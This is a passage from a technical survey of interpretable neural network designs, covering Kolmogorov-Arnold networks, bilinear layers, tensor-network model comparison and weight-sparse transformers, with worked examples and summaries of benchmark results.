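In 1957 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved that addition is the only function of several variables that one needs. If f is any continuous function of n features, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous curves for which

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ Φₖ(φₖ₁(x₁) + φₖ₂(x₂) + … + φₖₙ(xₙ))

where k runs from 1 to 2n + 1. With two features, this takes ten inner curves φ and five outer curves Φ. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, point out that the inner curves do not depend on f. The same ten inner curves serve for x₁ + x₂ and for x₁x₂, and only the outer curves differ.

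The inner curves can be extremely jagged, even fractal, and for decades most researchers considered the theorem useless for machine learning. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the theorem's pattern of curves and sums, but its networks learn both the inner and outer curves from data, use smooth splines, and can have any number of layers and units. The theorem's guarantee does not apply to these networks. Two layers of smooth curves with 2n + 1 hidden units cannot approximate every function well, so Liu and colleagues allow more layers.

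An ordinary network has a number on each connection and a fixed nonlinear function in each unit. A KAN has a learned curve on each connection, and its units only add. If h₁ to hₙ are the values in one layer, unit j in the next layer computes

φⱼ₁(h₁) + φⱼ₂(h₂) + … + φⱼₙ(hₙ)

Each curve is the sum of a fixed smooth function and a spline, each with an adjustable scale. A spline with more intervals can represent finer detail.

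### From a GAM to a stack of curves

With one layer and one output, the formula is φ₁(x₁) + … + φₙ(xₙ). This is a GAM without a link function, so a reader can answer all three reading questions from its curves, but its error on the bicycle table cannot fall below 100.

Adding a single curve Φ after the sum gives a GAM with a learned link. If Φ always rises, the model still cannot fit the bicycle table, because Φ preserves the order of the sums. But Φ does not have to rise everywhere. Let w be 1 on a working day and m be 1 at 8 am, as before, and let the inner curves be 2w and m.

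| | 2w + m | Φ(2w + m) |
|---|---|---|
| Day off, 1 pm | 0 | 300 |
| Day off, 8 am | 1 | 100 |
| Working day, 1 pm | 2 | 200 |
| Working day, 8 am | 3 | 400 |

Three curves now reproduce the table exactly. Both inner curves rise, yet 8 am has 200 fewer rentals than 1 pm on a day off and 200 more on a working day. The inner curves give each cell a distinct number, and Φ works like a lookup table. To find the effect of the hour, a reader has to know the kind of day, work out two positions on Φ and compare its heights there.

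Another KAN builds the interaction from the identity that also lets ReLU networks approximate products:

wm = ((w + m)² − (w − m)²) / 4

Its two hidden units hold w + m and w − m, which takes four straight lines. The outer curves are parabolas that also absorb the separate effects of the two features:

rentals = 300 + [100(w + m)² − 150(w + m)] + [−100(w − m)² + 50(w − m)]

At 8 am on a working day, the first bracket is 400 − 300 = 100 and the second is 0, so the prediction is 400. At 8 am on a day off, the brackets are −50 and −150, so the prediction is 100. Each outer curve contributes 150 of the 300 difference, and neither curve alone is the effect of anything a reader could name.

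When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply two numbers, it learned to use the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). For positive numbers, exp(ln x + ln y) would also work. So although a KAN's curves describe its parts exactly, quite different sets of curves can give the same predictions.

Some properties of the model can still be read directly from the network. If every curve on every path from a feature to the output rises, raising the feature can never lower the prediction. If training or pruning has removed enough connections, the diagram also shows which features never reach the same hidden unit. Such features cannot interact, by the same argument that Tsang and colleagues used for ordinary networks.

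### The original claims

Liu and colleagues presented KANs as more accurate and more interpretable than fully connected networks on small scientific problems. To demonstrate interpretability, they generated data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) and recovered the formula as follows:

1. Train a KAN with five hidden units and a penalty that favours few active curves.
2. Remove the four hidden units that have become useless.
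3. Recognise the remaining three curves as a sine, a square and an exponential, and replace each with that function, including an adjustable shift and scale.
4. Train the shifts and scales until the error all but vanishes.

The procedure depends on someone recognising the curves. For (u + v) / (1 + uv), the formula for adding velocities in relativity, Liu and colleagues had built a five-layer KAN by hand, but training produced a two-layer one. Two layers suffice because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). They acknowledge that such compression can make a KAN harder to interpret, since a reader who doesn't know the identity is unlikely to see the original formula in the curves.

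Real data gave more complicated formulas. In knot theory, a KAN predicted a knot's signature (a whole number that helps to tell knots apart) from three other quantities with 84.0% accuracy. Its formula is a long expression of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. Mathematicians had earlier used an ordinary network to help find a formula that is a single short fraction and reaches 83.1% accuracy.

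The evidence that KANs are more accurate than ordinary networks is mixed. On one differential equation, a KAN had a hundredth of an ordinary network's squared error and about a hundredth of its parameters, although KANs typically took ten times as long to train. Liu and colleagues note that the solution was a short formula, which may have favoured the KAN. On 27 formulas from physics textbooks, the two kinds of network did about equally well. On the knots, a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for an earlier network with 300,000. Soon afterwards, another laboratory reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters, so most of the difference in size came from an oversized baseline.

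### Comparisons at equal size and equal computation

A KAN connection has several parameters where an ordinary connection has one, so comparing networks with the same number of units favours the KAN. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, instead matched the networks by number of parameters or arithmetic operations. The ordinary networks did better on all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and six of eight other machine-learning datasets. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight mathematical formulas. With equal computation, they did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the rest.

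Yu and colleagues then gave the ordinary networks learned splines in place of fixed nonlinear functions. These networks matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas. Whether each connection had its own spline or shared one made little difference. The KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from the flexibility of splines, which doesn't require a separate spline on every connection.

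Splines take a lot of computation. *PowerMLP* (2024) counts 564 operations for a KAN with 24 parameters and 36 for an ordinary network with 25. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), KANs on 12 tabular datasets had roughly 16 times as many parameters as the ordinary networks and always took more than 30 seconds to train, while the ordinary networks rarely needed more than five. But a KAN can require less computation than an ordinary network if a small KAN is enough. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that the best KAN was much smaller than the best ordinary network and faster to train, though slightly less accurate on a range of measures.

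KANs have their strongest record on differential equations. Noorizadegan and colleagues list 26 comparisons on these problems, in which KANs did better than ordinary networks 22 times and tied four times. In *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2025) also report consistent gains in accuracy. However, all 26 comparisons use plain networks as the baseline, and Noorizadegan and colleagues caution that studies designed to be fair often contradict one another. The best type of curve also varies by equation, so a researcher who tries several types has more chances to find one that beats the baseline.

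### Reading 884,736 curves

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, July 2026) is the largest test of whether KAN curves can be read. It replaced the fully connected parts of a six-layer transformer with KAN layers of 384 inputs and 384 outputs, and reconstructed all 384 × 384 × 6 = 884,736 curves.

Only 0.4% of the curves were practically inactive, and 87.8% were clearly nonlinear, differing from their best straight line by more than 10% of their own size. When Alves and Vicente varied one input of an ordinary layer and set the others to zero, the median nonlinearity was similar, at 0.268 compared with 0.281 for the KAN's curves. Unlike the curves obtained this way, a KAN's curves are real parts of its calculation, and one can remove them separately. Removing the least active 20–25% hardly affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary network could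 also lose a similar share of its units with little effect.

Alves and Vicente tested whether the curves had simple descriptions by trying to fit each of the 50 most active in each layer with one of six standard functions, such as a straight line, a cubic or an S-shaped curve. They counted a fit as successful if its R-squared exceeded 0.99, and repeated the test for splines with different numbers of intervals.

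| Intervals per spline | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out text (cross-entropy) | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.371 |
| Curves that a standard function fits | 97% | 18.7% | 13.3% |

With two intervals, every curve is a combination of the same six basis functions, which limits how complicated it can be. Even in an untrained network, standard functions fitted about 63% of the curves. Training made the curves simpler, but most of that simplicity disappeared when the splines could take more complicated shapes. The added flexibility did not improve the model's predictions here, so someone who wants readable curves in this setting can use less flexible splines without making the predictions worse.

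A formula for a curve still does not explain what the curve is for, because the curve's input is the value of a hidden unit, which has no name and may help represent several concepts through superposition. With 884,736 curves, a complete list of formulas would be accurate, but nobody could use it to answer the reading questions.

The KAN variants had no consistent advantage on standard tests of language ability. Alves and Vicente trained two of them and two ordinary designs ten times each, then had them pick the acceptable sentence in each of 59,875 pairs. Average accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 63.1%. One KAN variant was 0.7 points ahead of the plain network, but the plain network was best on a supplementary set of sentences. All four designs scored at chance on a test of world knowledge.

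The two KAN variants in this comparison share curves among groups of units and use ordinary weights for the connections. The version with a separate spline on every connection, the one examined in the curve analysis, did worse on a smaller version of the sentence test, scoring about 59% compared with about 63%. In the small chat model used for that analysis, it also took about twice as long as the ordinary network to train and to generate text. In a single run, a larger model with 125 million parameters, in which a tiny network replaced the spline on each connection, had a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for the ordinary version. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.)

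### Products instead of curves

A KAN needs two layers of curves to build a product, the simplest interaction. A bilinear layer starts from products. It is a simplified form of the gated linear unit, which many current language models use in their fully connected layers. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. The bilinear version leaves out the nonlinear function, so unit k computes

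hₖ = (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x)

where aₖ and bₖ are lists of weights and aₖ·x is the weighted sum aₖ₁x₁ + … + aₖₙxₙ. An output is a weighted sum of the units, y = Σₖ pₖhₖ.

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term aₖᵢbₖⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of inputs. In matrix notation hₖ = xᵀ(aₖbₖᵀ)x, and adding up the units gives

y = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ pₖaₖbₖᵀ

The product xᵢxⱼ occurs twice in this sum, with coefficients Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ. Only their total affects the output, so one can replace both with their average. Q is then symmetric, and

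y = Σᵢ Qᵢᵢxᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

A single entry of Q, Qᵢⱼ, determines the interaction between features i and j. In the rectangle test, the difference of differences equals 2Qᵢⱼ times the product of the two side lengths, regardless of the rectangle's position or the other features' values. Checking one pair among 20 features therefore requires reading one matrix entry instead of testing 262,144 combinations of the other 18 features' values.

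Nothing in the formula involves three features at once. A bilinear layer with named features as inputs is a GA2M in which every curve is a parabola and every surface is a product. If one of the inputs is the constant 1, the layer can also represent straight lines and a constant. The bicycle table then has the following Q:

| | 1 | w | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | −50 | −100 |
| w | −50 | 0 | 200 |
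| m | −100 | 200 | 0 |

The two entries of 200 together make the interaction term 400wm. A layer can produce this term with one unit, (400w)(m), or with two units that compute (w + m)(w + m) and (w − m)(w − m) and have outgoing weights of 100 and −100. These two versions have completely different weights but the same Q. Reading Q therefore avoids the problem with networks A and B, the two ReLU networks that make the same predictions with contradictory weights. A small ambiguity remains when features are always 0 or 1. Since w² = w for such a feature, the −100 for a working day could instead be placed on the diagonal of Q.

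The reading questions have the same kind of answers as in a GA2M. Dividing the 400 between the hour and the kind of day still requires a convention. If feature i moves by Δ, the output changes by 2Δ(Qx)ᵢ + QᵢᵢΔ², where (Qx)ᵢ is the sum of the entries in row i of Q, each multiplied by its input. Changing a day off to a working day therefore raises the output by 2 × (−50 + 200) = 300 at 8 am and lowers it by 100 at 1 pm. General statements are also easy to check. The slope for feature i is 2(Qx)ᵢ, a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range lowers the sum.

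### Turning products into squares

With hundreds of inputs, Q has too many entries to read one by one. Linear algebra offers a more compact description. Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, each of length 1, that the matrix only stretches: Qvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. These are its eigenvectors, and the factors λᵢ are its eigenvalues. In terms of them, the output is

y = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

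The many products have become a sum of squares, one per eigenvector, with no cross terms.

For 400wm, Q has zeros on the diagonal and 200 in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 200 and −200, so

400wm = 200·((w + m)/√2)² − 200·((w − m)/√2)² = 100(w + m)² − 100(w − m)²

These are the two squares of the KAN identity, multiplied by 400. Each output of a bilinear layer is in effect a two-layer KAN whose inner functions are straight lines and whose outer functions are parabolas. Training a KAN may produce any of several identities, but the eigenvectors are calculated from Q and are unique up to sign if all the eigenvalues differ.

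If most eigenvalues are close to zero, a reader can ignore the corresponding squared terms and keep the few with large eigenvalues, which give the closest approximation to Q with that number of terms. Whether most eigenvalues are close to zero in trained layers is an empirical question.

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested it on networks with one bilinear layer that recognise handwritten digits. The paper computed Q for each digit's score and displayed the eigenvectors as images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to shapes that a 5 does not have. An earlier paper on the same method,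 *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The eigenvectors also revealed a fault in networks trained without added noise, which gave weight to pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues used these pixels to construct a faint pattern that made a network misclassify images, without running the network or optimising the pattern. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between eigenvectors and digits, because it rests on a correct prediction of the network's behaviour from its weights.

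They also tried a task with a known answer. The network had to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

That property can be a drawback elsewhere. In the earlier paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 has strokes at one slope as its positive part and strokes at another slope as its negative part. The images that most activated another eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that detects a horizontal line in the middle probably cancels this response, so a reader who looked at either square alone would misunderstand the network.

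### Bilinear layers in language models

A language model's hidden values have no names, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find concepts before and after a layer. They then used Q to calculate how the layer forms each output concept from pairs of input concepts. This calculation uses only the layer's weights, but the concepts depend on the autoencoders.

Their main example is from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One output concept becomes active when a negation such as "not" occurs together with a concept that makes words like "bad" more likely, and it shifts the prediction towards words like "good". Neither input concept has much effect alone. The matrix for this output has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. One would expect a product to give a pair of nearly equal size and opposite sign, like the 200 and −200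 of the bicycle table. The squares for these two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the concept's actual strength, and at 0.76 when the concept was active.

Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but they also checked many other concepts in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a concept was active, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most concepts. The result depends heavily on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low correlations might therefore result from a poor choice of concepts as well as from a complicated layer.

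In a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters, bilinear layers performed slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated unit that many current models use. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The SwiGLU version needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear version's loss. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU, because a bilinear layer is slightly faster to compute.

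An existing SwiGLU model can also be converted to a bilinear one. SwiGLU's nonlinear function, Swish, multiplies its input z by a factor, and a setting β controls how strongly that factor depends on z. At β = 0 the factor is a constant ½, and the unit becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, while training it on another 400 million tokens. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy given the same extra training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. The experiments did not test how well the converted model performs tasks.

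### What happens when layers are stacked

A second bilinear layer multiplies together sums of products from the first. The result is a polynomial of degree four, which can contain interactions between four features. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers allow interactions between up to 2ᴸ features, if there are that many.

The network remains an exact polynomial, but as layers are added it soon has too many coefficients to read. With 20 features and a constant input, each output has 231 different coefficients with one layer, 10,626 with two, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ with five. The network has far fewer weights than coefficients, so the weights cannot set all the coefficients independently. A reader still has to account for every term that contains a feature to find its total effect.

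In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues decompose a stack one layer at a time. They find the eigenvectors of the last layer for a given output, treat each one as an output of the previous layer, and repeat, which produces a tree. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, two layers have up to 90,000 branches for each digit. Most digits had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer, so they could concentrate on two branches. But the tree grows exponentially with depth, and they consider this decomposition unlikely to be useful by itself for very large models or models with attention.

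In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) avoid writing out the polynomial by treating the model as a tensor network. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of axes, and a tensor network stores a huge tensor as several small ones, here one per layer, with rules for combining them. To include attention, they replace its usual nonlinear step with a product of two simpler attention patterns, which makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five.

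They use the small tensors to calculate, layer by layer, how similar two models are as functions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two complete polynomials, and it equals 1 exactly when one model's output is always a positive multiple of the other's. The order and scale of the units do not affect it. For this class of models, one can therefore determine exactly, without test data, whether two sets of weights compute the same function.

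In one experiment, researchers trained a network further on photographs of house numbers, stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9, whatever they showed. Comparisons on clean images missed the change because the network behaved normally on them. The new score fell and showed that the change was in the output for 9. This method requires a copy of the model from before the change, and it does not identify what triggers the new behaviour. Because the score covers random inputs of every kind, including many that would never occur in use, a difference between two models may also have no practical importance. The largest language model tested was a transformer with two attention layers.

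Other recent work applies tensors to models that people already use. *TensorLens* (2026) rewrites an ordinary transformer as one large tensor that acts linearly on its input. But like Golden's linear maps, the tensor changes with every text, so it can't be used to make general statements about the model. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) builds products into the autoencoder, so that its concepts are quadratic functions of a layer's values. A reader can work out from the autoencoder's weights which combinations of values activate each concept. It can capture curved patterns that a single direction misses, though like other autoencoders it only approximates the layer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey from August, counts only three substantial works on interpretability in its field, among them bilinear layers and *TensorLens*.

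## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

A bilinear layer is readable because its units only multiply. Another approach is to keep the usual units and remove most of the connections between them. Researchers have tried this mainly on transformers.

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. At each position it has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. Every layer reads some channels and adds its results to others. A fully connected layer works on each position separately. An attention layer connects positions using several heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, then multiplies the current position's query by the key of every position so far. It then averages the values of those positions, giving far more weight to positions where this product is large.

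### Training with few connections

In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights at exactly zero. Each training step updates every weight, including those at zero, then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zero weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all weights and reduces the share kept over the first half of the run, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It also applies a milder limit to the units, setting three quarters of their values to zero for each input.

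An ordinary ("dense") network has a fixed number of units and can connect all of them, so it benefits from storing several concepts in the same units (superposition). A weight-sparse network can easily add units but has few connections, so it can save weights by giving each concept its own unit. For example, when five concepts share two units by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, writing them takes nine weights and reading them takes another nine, because four of the concepts involve both units and the fifth involves one. With a separate unit for each concept, writing and reading take five weights each.

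But the limit doesn't penalise every kind of superposition. One unit that holds p − q needs two weights for writing and two for reading, as many as two separate units would.

Nor is the network with the fewest connections always the easiest to read. Of the two ReLU networks for the bicycle table, network A has seven connections and network B has eight, so a limit of seven would exclude the more confusing one. But six are enough for

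rentals = 300 − 100·ReLU(w + 2m) + 400·ReLU(w + 2m − 2)

with w for a working day and m for 8 am as before. Each unit in network A has a meaning that a reader could name, but neither unit does here. As in the KAN with three curves, the weighted sum only gives each cell of the table its own number.

### Circuit size as a measure

Gao and colleagues compare models by counting the connections each needs for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens in a piece of Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. A node is one unit of a fully connected layer, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest circuit through a fully connected layer reads one channel, passes it through one unit and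 writes to one channel, so it has three nodes and two edges.

For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task. It freezes every other node at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). The program learns which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on their number. The usual target loss is 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token. A model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges over the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

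The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two units in the first fully connected layer respond to the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first unit's result as its key and the second's as its value.
3. The query at the last position is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
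4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

A reader can see from this what the opening mark contributes and what would happen if it changed. The two units and two attention channels have 41 edges, nine of which are in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues hope that one could find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. Some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single concept throughout the training data, but others don't.

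Another circuit determines whether a list is nested, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and compares this average with a threshold. This averaging should make the model mistake a long nested list for a flat one. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 otherwise, two brackets among 100 tokens average 0.02, while one bracket among ten averages 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and found that dense models of similar ability make it too. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error.

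These correct predictions about new inputs are better evidence than a small edge count. But the main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues probably would not have found this circuit by following the weights alone. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand.

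### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. They were sufficient for the task and also necessary, since removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. The wider model can place those weights in more ways, and each unit has fewer of them. Larger models therefore offer a better tradeoff between capability and readability, but nobody has yet shown how to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge.

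Gao and colleagues estimate that the models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Most of the speed of a modern graphics processor comes from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. They can't be used efficiently here because the nonzero weights are scattered. During training, any zero weight may become nonzero again, so the program has to compute updates for the zero weights too.

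Better software could make this training more efficient, and Gao and colleagues had not optimised their software for speed. They still expect it to always be less efficient than ordinary training, even on specialised chips, because wiring that can carry any weight to any place takes up space. They conclude that training a leading model this way will remain infeasible.

### Bridges to dense models

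If the largest models have to stay dense, a sparse model could still help to explain them. Gao and colleagues train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with bridges. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's residual stream at one layer into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. Training penalises conversion errors, as well as any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other. With L layers there are 2ᴸ possible hybrids, so training uses only those with a single crossing.

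They tested this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that holds the type of quotation mark. They changed the channel's value on a double-quoted string to its value for a single-quoted one and transferred the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In the second task, a similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker. Both results suggest that the dense model uses the information in these channels, but they do not establish that it computes the answer with the same circuit.

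Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense models share common circuit patterns. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how hard this is to test. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict steps in simple logical proofs, and compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. They measured overlap as the number of items in both models' top-ten lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.163 for groups of connections, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance. It was 0.666 for attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and breaking the ties at random instead of in a fixed order reduced the overlap to 0.028. In a pair of examples they examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from input to output, but through different components.

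Making an existing model sparse would take much less compute, but simply removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned an image transformer in this way and found that, at equal fidelity, its circuits became slightly larger, with their share of all nodes rising by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used further training to reduce attention connections to about 0.4% in models with up to 7 billion weights, without raising the loss. This simplifies the routes between positions but leaves the fully connected layers dense. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many units in a fully connected layer can be active at once, to eight in its main model. Most units then respond to a single concept, and a moderate increase in width can make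 up for the loss in accuracy. However, limiting active units does not limit connections. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to ensure that concepts have few connections.

### Small circuits that mislead

A pruning program that rewards small circuits might find one that the full model does not use. Drori (2026) tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks about pronouns. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

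Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, which was to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the full model to have learned the task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the full model works the way the circuit does.

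Circuits for real tasks could be wrong too. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gave the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that followed the wrong rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

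One cause is that the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. Removing most nodes makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits but did not reliably make them generalise better.

In most experiments, Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not necessarily weight-sparse training itself. We don't yet know whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under a stricter method. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because it correctly predicted mistakes of the unpruned model.

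### Testing single weights

One way to avoid choosing a task is to ask what each weight does across all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for a sample of nonzero weights from fully connected layers:

1. Set one weight to zero (ablate it) and measure how much each next-token prediction changes.
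2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Have a language model write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each is a short Python function that is true or false at any given position.
4. Score the rules and keep the best.

To score a rule, the program measures how much the loss increases when the weight is removed. Recovery is the share of this increase that disappears when the program restores the weight only where the rule is true, and inverse is the share that disappears when it restores the weight only where the rule is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a rule passes if it scores at least 0.75. Rules that are true at more than half of all positions do not count. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" had a recovery of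 100% and an inverse of 0%. A rule that is true at a random half of the positions would score about 0.5.

A rule might fit only the text it was based on, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also scored it on new text. The strictest measure, the robust rate, uses ten more slices of text. A weight counts only if its average score is at least 0.75 and clearly higher than noise could produce.

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Ten new slices (robust) |
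|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. The sparse model's advantage is less than 2:1 on a single new slice, but grows to more than 6:1 on ten. Many apparent successes in the dense models depended on the choice of text.

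The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the three measures and lies between the robust rates and the rates for one new slice. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the rates for one new slice, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The robust rates are the better guide to how many weights have a dependable description. Even these depend on which language model writes the rules. Using a different one changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but never changed the ranking of the models.

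A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it does. The rule "it is a working day" would get a perfect score for the outgoing weight of the working-day unit in both bicycle networks, A and B, even though the two weights have opposite signs.

### The weights without a description

Even in the sparse models, 85% and 90% of the nonzero weights have no rule that passes the robust test. Some of these weights hardly affect the predictions. One unit in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech and has 86 nonzero input weights, but 66 of them have effects too small to measure. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect in the sparse models have a rule that passes.

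Other weights may have a clear use that the rules cannot express. One weight helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. Its best score was −0.98 with rules based only on the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rules could also use the previous eight tokens. Rules about meaning, or about text further back, might explain more weights. But some weights may serve several unrelated purposes, and the test can't distinguish these from weights that need a better rule.

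Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of weights in the sparse models have an explanation. By this count, a model with 99% of its weights at zero would be 99% explained even if nobody understood the remaining weights. Zeros are more informative about interactions, because they can rule out an interaction between two inputs by keeping them from reaching the same unit. Within one layer, this excludes most pairs. Over many layers it excludes far fewer, because if each unit takes input from four others, eight layers contain 4⁸, or 65,536, paths into a single unit. A statement about the whole model would have to account for all of these paths, including those through weights that nobody can yet describe.

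## What interpretable models cost in accuracy and training

Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones. Interpretable models for tabular data need far less computation, and some researchers doubt that they have to be any less accurate than other models. Rudin makes the best-known case for this view, starting from the fact that a dataset rarely has a single best model.

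### Many models with almost the same error

Breiman noticed that a large class of models often contains very different models whose error is close to the lowest in the class. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, and saw it as a reason not to trust any single model as a description of nature. Rudin concludes instead that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to understand.

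Noisy outcomes let more models pass. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A model that would be wrong in a share e of cases without the flips is now wrong in a share

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

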